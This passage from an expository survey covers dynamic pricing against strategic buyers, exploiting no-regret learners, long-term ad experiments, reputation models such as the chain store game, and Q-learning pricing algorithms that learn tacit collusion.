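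4. It repeats the process with the new interval, which is three-quarters as wide as the old one.

The delay is costly mainly at the start, when the seller knows so little that its safe price is zero. With γ = 0.9, the first two waits last 37 and 40 rounds, during which the buyer gets everything free. Later waits are longer, but the seller loses little because the safe price is close to the buyer's value.

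The losses allowed in the proof add up to less than 300 over a million rounds, compared with Monotone's bound of about 32,000. At γ = 0.99 the total is about 3,700. But because most of the loss comes early, the improvement is much smaller in short relationships. Over 1,000 rounds with the less patient buyer, the seller may still lose about a third of the possible revenue.

When the buyer's value varies, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of order √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the buyer's patience, measured by T_γ, adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. A seller who doesn't know how patient the buyer is can run parallel searches with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The buyer may distort the results of searches with short delays, but those with long enough delays keep the true value inside their intervals. The seller relies on the largest group of slow searches whose intervals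 overlap.

Other work has narrowed the gap between the regret sellers can achieve and the lower bound. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that Monotone and a broad family of similar algorithms cannot improve on regret of order √T, and presents an algorithm outside that family that comes within a factor of log T of the lower bound. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) lets the buyer choose from a menu of contracts, each stating what the buyer gets and pays. Regret is then of order T_γ, which no method can beat. A seller who posts single prices cannot avoid an additional term that grows like log log T, but this is only about 2.6 after a million rounds. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses delay outside pricing, where a principal has to rely on an agent's reports, so that the agent reports and acts almost as if only the present round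 mattered.

These guarantees depend on the buyer knowing about the delay and believing the seller will stick to it. A seller who has just seen the buyer accept 0.7 would like to charge 0.7 immediately, and a buyer who expects this will refuse. The method is also impractical when patient firms trade infrequently. A firm that orders weekly and discounts the future by about 5 per cent a year has a weekly discount factor of 0.999, which requires a delay of 11,513 weeks, or 221 years.

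### Planning against a no-regret learner

The patient buyer plans around a learning algorithm. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much such a planner can earn in other games. They compare its earnings with the Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, when the other player then chooses the best response. Under mild assumptions, a planner can earn close to this amount per round against any no-regret learner. It only has to keep playing the same mixture until the learner finds the best response.

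In some games the planner can earn more by changing its behaviour partway through. The table gives a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the planner's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg payoff is 0. It would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid and the planner gets −2.

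Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds. Left then has the best total at 5, while Right would have earned 0 and Mid −500. The planner switches to Bottom, and within about five rounds Left loses its lead to Right. Mid is the best reply to Bottom, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to bring its total back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the planner earns about 990, or almost 1 per round over the whole game.

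The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. Its records misled it because they give the first half of the game as much weight as the second. Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works on all "mean-based" algorithms, which almost always choose among the actions with the best totals so far. These include EXP3 and the widely used multiplicative weights algorithm. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) points out that a no-regret guarantee limits the learner's losses relative to its own benchmark but sets no comparable limit on what a planner can earn.

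Swap regret is a stricter measure that detects the problem. It is how much a learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and playing it every time it had played that action. In the example, playing Mid whenever it played Right would have earned the learner 495 more. If swap regret is sublinear, the planner can't earn more than about its Stackelberg payoff per round, because each action the learner plays must be close to the best reply to the planner's average behaviour in the rounds when the learner plays it. The planner could have committed to that average from the start, so it earns no more than its Stackelberg payoff in each group of rounds. A learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning.

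A learner with no swap regret may still do badly, because the planner's Stackelberg payoff can be very high. For example, a buyer who could commit to refusing every price above 0.01 would gain 0.79 per round out of a possible 0.8, so limiting the buyer to its Stackelberg payoff would hardly help the seller.

It is also not always wise for both sides to use such algorithms. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomizes, at least one player would gain substantially by switching from no-swap-regret learning to its Stackelberg strategy. A planner who does not know the learner's payoffs has to discover this strategy through play. In some games, this takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner but a manageable number against any no-swap-regret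 learner, even though the latter is better protected.

According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the planner's payoff may fall towards the Stackelberg level very slowly as the learner's swap regret approaches zero. Games where players have private information or move in sequence require stronger conditions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that keep regret low without letting an auctioneer profit from anticipating them.

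*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that a learner with a budget, such as an advertiser, cannot guarantee low regret against every opponent. It recommends that the learner choose the best response to calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. A planner then earns no more than roughly its Stackelberg payoff under the budget, and the learner still has low regret as long as the other side's behaviour stays the same.

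### Users who learn to ignore ads

Delay works on strategic buyers because they refuse a price only to get lower ones later. It doesn't help with a user who has stopped looking at advertisements, because that user expects no reward for ignoring them and may go on ignoring them after they improve.

Google studied this habit in the early 2010s. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured "ads blindness", a drop in people's willingness to interact with ads on Google's search pages, and its opposite, "sightedness". The usual method, an A/B test, randomly assigns some users to a new version of a service and compares them with users of the old one. Such tests often last only days, while habits develop over months.

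For example, suppose that showing more ads immediately raises clicks by 6 per cent, but users gradually become 8 per cent less willing to click, with half the change happening in the first month. Clicks are still up by about 3.7 per cent on day 14. They fall below the original level after about 53 days and end up 2.5 per cent below it. A two-week test would lead the company to adopt a change that eventually reduces clicks.

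Running the same test for longer doesn't isolate the effect of users' changing habits, because the direct effect of the new version also shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. If the total effect falls from 6 to 4 per cent, analysts can't tell how much of the drop comes from users' habits. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models, because the learned effects were often much smaller than the direct ones.

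They solved this by comparing the groups after the treatment ended. Both groups then saw the same version, so any remaining difference must have come from what they saw before. If the treatment in the example lasted 90 days, the treated users would afterwards click about 7 per cent less than the others on identical pages.

This comparison gives no answer until the treatment is over, which may take months. To follow users' habits as they developed, Google added another group that saw the new version for only one day. Google chose new members for this group each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old version. On that day both groups saw the same pages, but only the permanent group had been seeing them for weeks. Google called the design "cookie-cookie-day" because it identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers.

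Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes these shifts in clicking to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. From 2011, Google gave more weight to users' satisfaction after clicks when it ranked ads. On phones, where users' learning had strong effects, it cut the number of ads by about half over two years and reported benefits for both users and revenue.

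These are a company's findings about its own business, and cookies track people imperfectly. Users who delete their cookies drop out of the permanent group, so those who remain might be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality reliably predicted the results, or why stronger treatments had larger effects. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, studied similar changes among LinkedIn members, whom the company can recognize by their accounts.

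Showing people fewer ads doesn't always make them use a service much more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82 per cent of their ads increased their time on the platform by only 6 per cent. This is consistent with Google's result, since people can learn to ignore ads without leaving the site. But it suggests a platform may have less to gain from showing fewer ads if it cares mainly about how long people stay.

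### Long-run experiments today

Most companies still rely on short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Typical tests last from three days to three months, although at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or longer. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, so they cannot follow each one for long.

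The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time. The exceptions are more common when a change affects the quality of what users see, as in these examples collected by Sigerson and colleagues:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
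|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some quality rules in its ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

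In each case, users needed time to learn how good the service had become. Two months may be too short to reveal such learning, which makes the Netflix figure less reassuring. Even if that figure held everywhere, a platform running 10,000 tests a year would make about 500 decisions that a two-month test would have changed. Effects can also grow without changing direction. In a study of ads on the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

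To avoid waiting, analysts predict long-term effects from short-term ones. Sigerson and colleagues found that the simplest prediction, the short-term effect on the outcome the company cares about, is often hard to improve on. More elaborate formulas based on ordinary usage data can mislead, since people who use a service heavily today may keep doing so only because they have more free time. Formulas based on past experiments are more trustworthy, but few companies have run the many long experiments they require. The workshop concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

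Statisticians are trying to make better use of companies' existing experiments. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) predicts the long-term effect of a new test by combining its early results with a large store of completed tests. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) also accounts for users who leave. An average over the remaining users can look good even if a change has driven many others away. Users who never return are like the supplier who never forgives, while those who stay may slowly regain their trust in the company.

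### Users who change what they ask

Habits also affect tests of language models, because users decide what to ask partly based on earlier answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an old and a new model that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the new one 70 per cent.

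The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to try something harder. Suppose 100 users start with a routine request to each model, and 90 in each group make a second request. With the old model, 80 of the second requests are routine and 10 are difficult, and 83 per cent succeed. With the new model, 10 are routine and 80 are difficult, and only 72 per cent succeed. The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but it does worse in a live test because users give it harder work.

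A benchmark that gives both models the same requests would favour the new one. But it would not measure how each model changes its users' behaviour, which also matters to a company choosing between them. Li therefore recommends reporting which tasks users attempted and how well the model did on each. Otherwise, developers could raise the overall success rate by steering users towards easier requests.

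Users' old habits can also hide an improvement. If users gave up asking the old model for help with a task, they may not ask the new one either, even if it does the task well. A short test would then show no benefit unless some of them happened to try again.

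## How a chain store profits from being remembered

Memory can also help an agent, since a counterpart that remembers how firmly the agent behaved in the past may stop testing it. Economists have studied this mainly through the chain store game, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in the 1970s. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the store either fights it with a price war or accommodates it by sharing the market. Later entrants know what happened in earlier towns. Each town gives these payoffs:

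| | Store | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | 0 | ½ |
| Entrant enters, store fights | −1 | −½ |

An entrant does better to stay out if it thinks the probability of a fight is above one half. Fighting an entrant costs the store 1 more than accommodating it, but keeping one later entrant out is worth 2. So it seems that the store should fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

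### Why nobody believes the threat

Game theory predicts otherwise if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns. The argument starts from the last town and works backwards:

1. In town 20 the store has nobody left to frighten. Accommodating earns 0 and fighting earns −1, so it accommodates, and the entrant, who can work this out, enters.
2. In town 19 a fight could pay only by deterring the last entrant. But that entrant will enter whatever happens, so the store accommodates here too, and the entrant enters.
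3. The same reasoning applies to town 18, and so on back to town 1.

All 20 businesses enter and the store earns nothing, when it would have earned 40 by deterring them. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the conflict between this result and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) asks what entrant 101 should do if the store has fought all 100 before it. According to the theory, the entrant should still enter, because it was certain from the start that the store would accommodate, and evidence can't change a belief held with certainty.

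If there is no last town, the store can threaten credibly, much as a grim-trigger player can. But it is then also possible that everyone enters and the store always accommodates, and the theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

### A small chance that the store always fights

Two articles published together in 1982 resolved the paradox by making entrants slightly less certain about the store. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), entrants believe there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), they suspect that the store follows a simple fixed rule, such as always fighting. Economists now call a player who always follows one fixed strategy a commitment type. The store's reputation is the probability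 that entrants assign to its being this type.

An ordinary store that accommodates once proves that it is ordinary, and from then on Selten's argument applies. If it fights, entrants remain unsure whether it is strong. Kreps and Wilson calculate that, with these payoffs, an entrant stays out if it thinks the store is strong with probability above (½)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. If entrants start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the store is strong, the first 17 stay out and the store earns 34 without fighting anyone. Even a belief of one in a thousand keeps entrants out as long as ten or more towns remain.

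With three towns left, the 10 per cent belief is below the 12.5 per cent threshold, so the next business enters. An ordinary store then fights with probability one third. If it always accommodated, entrants would take any fight as proof of a strong store, so the ordinary store would gain by fighting. But entrants would learn nothing from a fight if it always fought, so fighting would not deter the next entrant. Since a strong store always fights, the overall chance of a fight is 40 per cent. After a fight, the belief that the store is strong rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25 per cent, which makes the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out.

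Milgrom and Roberts find that the store rarely has to carry out its threat. As the entrants' doubt shrinks towards zero, the probability of a price war does too, but the probability that the threat deters entry does not. Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the entrants need not doubt the store itself. Each might know that the store is ordinary but be unsure whether the others know. The store would then have a reason to fight to impress the others, so each entrant would have a reason to stay out.

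These results depend on which commitment type the entrants consider possible. A small chance that the store always accommodates, for example, would change nothing. Wolitzky describes a 1986 theorem that, in games between long-lived players, theorists can obtain a wide range of outcomes by choosing a suitable commitment type.

### At most six fights

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this problem by asking only how much the store is sure to earn. Their result allows for many commitment types at once, as long as one of them always plays the action to which the store would most like to commit. The store faces an endless series of entrants, each of whom decides once and cares only about its own payoff. Suppose the first entrant gives the always-fighting type a probability of 1 per cent, and an ordinary store decides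 to fight everyone. Wolitzky's version of the proof then runs as follows:

1. Let μ be an entrant's belief that the store always fights, and let q be the total probability it gives to a fight. q is at least μ, because an ordinary store might fight too.
2. If the business enters and the store fights, Bayes' rule changes the next entrant's belief to μ/q, since the always-fighting type would have fought for certain.
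3. A business enters only if q is at most ½. Each fight therefore at least doubles the belief.
4. After k fights the belief is at least 0.01 · 2ᵏ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so k is at most log(0.01)/log(½) ≈ 6.6.

At most six businesses can therefore enter. After six fights the belief is at least 64 per cent, which is more than enough to keep the next business out. Entrants may never become sure that the store is the always-fighting type, but they stay out once they expect a fight.

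In the worst case for the store, all six fights come at the start. Its average payoff per round, with discount factor γ, is then

−(1 − γ⁶) + 2γ⁶ = 3γ⁶ − 1

Always fighting is one of the options open to the store, so it must earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium, even if its actual strategy is different. As γ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches 2, the store's Stackelberg payoff. The number of fights grows only with the logarithm of the entrants' scepticism:

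| Entrants' initial belief | Most fights | Guarantee at γ = 0.9 | Guarantee at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| 1 per cent | 6 | 0.59 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| One in a million | 19 | none | 1.48 |

In the "none" case the formula gives a negative number, while a store that always accommodates can be sure of 0.

The store must also survive its price wars. If each one had a 20 per cent chance of bankrupting it, the store would survive six only about a quarter of the time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the expected length of such a game may be much shorter than the time opponents need to learn, which stops a player from building a reputation. In one of its examples, a successful attack on a currency could topple the central bank.

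Levine and Fudenberg add that their result needs changing when one side moves first, because the other side's strategy may then stay hidden. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because every firm that enters its market tests its response, and it does well when firms stay out. A restaurant does have the problem, because it can't show that its food is good if nobody visits.

### What an experiment costs

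In learning theory, the agent is usually the learner, and the guarantees rely on it trying different actions. Here the entrants are learning, and the store profits by acting the same way from the first round. If the store experiments, the entrants will find it harder to learn what the store wants them to learn.

Suppose a store with γ = 0.99 has scared off all entrants, until one enters by mistake. Accommodating this entrant would save the store 1, but it would also reveal that the store is ordinary, and every later business might then enter. The discounted value of all later rounds without entry is 2 · 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 198, so the store would risk 198 to gain 1. A store that minimized its external regret would still learn to accommodate, because accommodating beats fighting by 1 in every round in which somebody enters. Mini-batching would not help, because the first block of accommodation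 would spoil all later blocks of fighting.

The store therefore has to know from the start which policy is worth committing to, and the theorem does not identify it. Kreps and Wilson also consider entrants who profit from entering even if the store fights. A store that fought such entrants forever would lose 1 in each round. The store has to fight for a while to find out which kind of entrant it faces, and if it then gives up, it shows other entrants that it can be worn down.

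An agent may be able to experiment a little and still keep a good reputation. Entrants stay out as long as they expect a fight more than half the time, so a store that fought 90 per cent of entrants, chosen at random, would also deter them. In later work, Fudenberg and Levine extended the bound to commitment types who randomize in this way. If entrants already think such a store is possible, an agent that accommodates one entrant in ten can build a reputation for being one, and a single accommodation doesn't prove otherwise. If they consider only a store that always fights, the agent loses its reputation the first time it accommodates an entrant.

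### Counterparts who also plan ahead

A business that decides once cares only about what the store will do now. A counterpart that expects to meet the agent again must also consider how the agent would react if the counterpart behaved differently. It cannot learn this from a record in which it never made that change.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives an example adapted from the economist Klaus Schmidt. The agent takes the same cooperative action in every round. If the counterpart gives its best reply, both earn 10. If it gives a second reply, it earns 9 and the agent loses 7. In one equilibrium the counterpart alternates between the two replies, because it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent would punish any other pattern for ever. Alternating earns it 9.5 on average. Always giving the best reply would earn it 10 if the agent did not punish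 it and at most 1 if the agent did, for an expected payoff of at most 9.1. The agent therefore averages 1.5 instead of 10, even though the counterpart knows exactly what the agent will do in the next round.

This can happen even if the agent is much more patient than its counterpart. According to Wolitzky, equal patience creates a further difficulty. A more patient agent is willing to demonstrate its commitment for longer, but a more patient counterpart needs to be more convinced before it responds, and the two effects grow in proportion. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997 that two very patient players can earn almost nothing in equilibrium even when they want exactly the same thing. In their game, each player earns 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other always chooses it.

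The chain store does better because its interests conflict with the entrant's. An entrant can guarantee itself 0 by staying out, and it can do no better against a store that always fights. The entrant therefore has no further punishment to fear if it stays out. Mailath and Samuelson show that in such games a player who is patient enough can secure its Stackelberg payoff even against one long-lived opponent, as long as the opponent's patience stays fixed. This guarantee does not extend to a buyer and a supplier who both gain from trust.

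If each side doubts the other's toughness, both have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of chicken. The store keeps fighting and the entrant keeps entering, each hoping the other will give up first, and both lose money until one does.

### Reputations that wear out

Entrants can see whether the store fought, but customers often see only an imperfect sign of how hard a firm tried. The standard example is the product-choice game, in which a firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses a premium or a basic product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

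| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The customer buys the premium product only if high effort is more likely than not. Suppose high effort leads to a good review 90 per cent of the time and low effort 40 per cent of the time. If customers know the firm is ordinary, it can earn at most 1.8 per round, because customers must sometimes punish it for bad reviews that were not its fault. If they think there is a small chance that it always chooses high effort, a very patient firm can be sure of almost 2 per round.

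That figure is an average calculated at the start. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that customers almost surely find out eventually that the firm is ordinary. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that it always makes an effort, and expect an ordinary firm never to do so. A bad review lowers their belief only to about 94 per cent, so they keep buying the premium product. The firm can therefore make low effort for one round, earn 3 instead of 2, and lose almost nothing by it. But about six rounds of low effort in a row will, on average, lower the belief to one half, and customers will switch to the basic product.

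A more disciplined firm only delays this decline. If customers expected even an ordinary firm to make an effort in every round, they would learn nothing about its type from reviews, and the firm would have no reason to make the effort. It must therefore slack off now and then, and over time customers will see this in the reviews. Perfect monitoring can prevent the decline, because a single lapse then exposes the firm and can trigger immediate punishment.

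The two theorems are compatible because they concern different periods. At γ = 0.99, anything after round 1,000 hardly counts in the firm's calculation, so a reputation that collapses then has already benefited the firm, though customers who arrive late are worse off. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains that the firm could keep its reputation by always making an effort, but does better by occasionally exploiting it.

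Noisy reviews also make reputations sensitive to what customers expect of a committed firm. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, supposes that customers expect slightly too much. In this example, they might expect a committed firm to get good reviews 91 per cent of the time, when even constant effort produces only 90 per cent. No strategy can then produce the record they expect, and a very patient firm can earn no more than the 1.8 available to a firm with no reputation. Any such error, however small, has the same effect in the limit. But a gap of one percentage point takes thousands of reviews to detect, so a less patient firm might still profit from its reputation in the meantime.

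A mistaken standard does less harm if the firm can meet it. Suppose the commitment type makes an effort in 80 per cent of rounds, which produces 80 per cent good reviews, but customers expect 81 per cent. An ordinary firm can meet that expectation by making an effort in 82 per cent of rounds, and Vong proves that it then benefits as if that were the commitment type's real strategy.

### The honest mechanic's problem

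A wish to look good can also prevent trade that would benefit both sides. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki gave the best-known example in 2003. In their model, half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, but motorists can't tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see a mechanic's past repairs but not whether they were necessary.

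Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one costs 2. A motorist then hires the mechanic only if the chance that the mechanic is bad is at most two thirds. If motorists initially put that chance at 10 per cent, four engine replacements in a row raise it to 64 per cent. A fifth would raise it to 78 per cent, and motorists would stop hiring the mechanic.

Suppose a good mechanic has had to replace four engines in a row, and the fifth car needs a new engine too. The mechanic cares about the customer's result, so an honest repair is worth 1, but it loses all future customers. A useless tune-up is worth −2, but it proves that the mechanic is not the bad kind, who never does tune-ups. With a discount factor above ¾, the mechanic does the tune-up. The fifth motorist foresees this and stays away, since a mechanic who gives every car a tune-up is wrong half the time. A fourth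 replacement would therefore lose all future customers, so the mechanic would avoid that one too, and the fourth motorist also stays away. The same argument applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first. As a result, a very patient mechanic earns almost nothing, even though nine in ten mechanics are good.

The good mechanic would have less to fear if motorists remembered less. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation, examines motorists who see only the most recent repairs. With a short enough record, there is an equilibrium in which the mechanic does the right repair each time, but with a long one, a patient mechanic behaves as if motorists saw everything. The dissertation also considers motorists who look up a random sample of past repairs in which older ones appear less and less often. If older repairs drop out of the sample fast enough, the mechanic always does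 what is best in the present round. This helps the mechanic, whose immediate interest is an honest repair, but in the product-choice game it would lead the firm to make no effort.

### Records that forget

In Cripps and colleagues' model, reputations wear out because customers see a firm's whole history and eventually learn too much from it. One bad review lowers a lifetime average of 10,000 reviews by about 0.01 percentage points, but it lowers an average of the last 20 by 5 points. A firm scored only on its recent reviews therefore always has something to lose from a bad one.

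Mehmet Ekmekci built on this idea in 2011 with a model of rating systems like those on online marketplaces. An intermediary sees every review but shows buyers only the seller's current rating, which takes one of a fixed number of grades. If buyers think there is a small chance that the seller is a commitment type, a suitable rating system has an equilibrium in which the seller can expect almost its Stackelberg payoff at every point in its history, not only at the start. Without that initial doubt, hiding the reviews doesn't benefit the seller. Ekmekci also designed other rating systems that make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense.

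Buyers may also see little of a seller's past because they have to pay to look further back. In a model of this kind that Qingmin Liu published in 2011, the seller goes through cycles of building up trust and exploiting it. Wolitzky describes a related model by Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in which buyers see a fixed number of recent rounds. Their trust grows gradually with the time since the seller last cheated. Once the last cheating has dropped off the record, an ordinary seller always cheats again. If buyers see 12 rounds, an ordinary seller is therefore most dangerous when all 12 are honest. Buyers still trust a seller with that record because an honest commitment type would have the same one.

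Harry Pei more recently studied buyers who see only how often the seller took each action in the last K rounds, not in which order. For one class of payoffs, a patient seller can secure nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1. But buyers are sure of nearly the best possible result only if K is below some limit. With a longer record, more buyers can see that the seller cheated, but each has less reason to punish the cheating.

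A reputation can also last if the seller might change, for instance by getting a new owner. Wolitzky reports a result for a player whose type is redrawn with a small probability ρ in each round. At any point in an equilibrium, this player can expect a payoff roughly as high as that of a player who starts with a reputation of ρ times the original belief. If ρ is 0.1 per cent and the original belief is 1 per cent, that reputation is one in 100,000, which in the chain store game means at most 16 fights. A store that has given in can therefore start building a reputation again, because entrants can never rule out that tougher management has taken over. This works only if entrants can't see whether the management has changed. The same question arises for a software agent whose developer may replace the model behind it without changing its name.

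## Pricing algorithms that punish rivals

A chain store fights entrants to keep later ones out. Firms that already share a market can make a similar threat to start a price war if one of them lowers its price. When every firm expects this, all of them can charge more than they would under competition, without ever discussing prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing software can learn it by trial and error.

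### Two sellers that start with no knowledge

In the simulated market, two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. A firm that undercuts its rival wins some but not all of the rival's customers. If each firm chose its best price for a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

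Each firm uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The algorithm knows nothing about demand or about its rival, and it sees only the two prices from the previous round. It keeps a table with 225 rows, one for each possible pair of previous prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it can charge now. Each entry estimates the discounted value of all future profits if the algorithm charges that price in that situation. Every round has four steps:

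1. The algorithm finds the row for the previous round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With probability e^(−0.000004t) in round t, it charges a random price instead.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price. The two new prices determine the row for the next round.
4. It replaces the entry it has just used with 0.85 times the old value plus 0.15 times a new estimate, which is the profit it has just earned plus 0.95 times the highest entry in the next row.

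The algorithm explores a great deal. It still picks random prices in two-thirds of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped each session once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

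Over 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain was 85 per cent. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across different learning speeds and amounts of exploration. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

A common outcome was a price of 1.78, 21 per cent above the competitive price. At that price, the two firms together earn about 0.20 more per round than under competition, while buyers lose about 0.27 from paying more and buying less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment protects cooperation that benefits everyone in the game. Here it protects cooperation between sellers at the buyers' expense, and the buyers cannot punish anyone because in this model they simply react to the current price.

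### A forced price cut

High prices could also mean that the algorithms had not learned that a price cut would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues let each pair settle, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, and then let both resume their learned strategies.

The rival retaliated in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, it lowered its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The algorithm that had made the cut charged only slightly more than that. Both prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the episode was over after five to seven rounds. Prices stayed above the competitive level even at the lowest point of the price war. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it lowered the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

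Grim trigger would punish far more severely. The table gives the discounted value of a firm's profits, at a discount factor of 0.95, if both firms charge 1.78 and it cuts its price to 1.60 for one round:

| Rival's reaction | Value of the firm's profits |
|---|---|
| No cut, so no reaction | 6.46 |
| Ignores the cut | 6.49 |
| One round at 1.54, then back to 1.78 | 6.42 |
| Gradual return, as in the experiment | about 6.2 |
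| Competitive price for ever (grim trigger) | 4.59 |

Grim trigger, which punishes a price cut permanently, would cost the firm 29 per cent of its value. Calvano and colleagues never observed it, and they think exploration explains why. One accidental price cut during exploration would leave two grim-trigger players stuck in a price war until both happened to raise their prices together, so only cooperation that can restart survives this kind of training. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives theoretical conditions under which the strategies of Q-learning firms amount to grim trigger, and others under which prices rise step by step after a price war.

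### How one remembered round is enough

Nobody programs the algorithms to retaliate or tells them that a rival might. Suppose an algorithm randomly charges 1.60 when both prices were 1.78. Its profit in that round rises from about 0.32 to 0.36. But the cut moves it to the row of its table for a low price followed by the rival's reaction. If the rival usually responds by charging 1.54, the entries in that row are low, and Step 4 uses them to lower the entry for the price cut. After enough repetitions, that entry falls below the one for staying at 1.78, and the algorithm stops cutting its price except at random.

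One round at 1.54 costs about 0.07, more than twice what the price cut gains, so a single round of punishment would be enough to make the cut unprofitable. The punishment lasts longer than that because the algorithms respond to their own low prices from the previous round. If both prices are 1.54, the next might be 1.62, then 1.70, and so on back to 1.78.

When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, the algorithms could not react to a rival's price cut, and profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the algorithms gave less weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16 per cent, most of which could come from the limited set of prices the algorithms could choose from.

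### Punishment or poor exploration?

Critics suspect that some or all of these high prices come from incomplete learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several experiments that suggest this. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes let short-sighted algorithms update their estimates for every price in each round, including prices they had not charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. Other researchers got high prices from bandit algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish rivals.

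In a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues argue that their algorithms explore at random, which leads to genuine collusion, while those Asker and co-authors studied explore mechanically. Their 2020 article also gives evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next round. A system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

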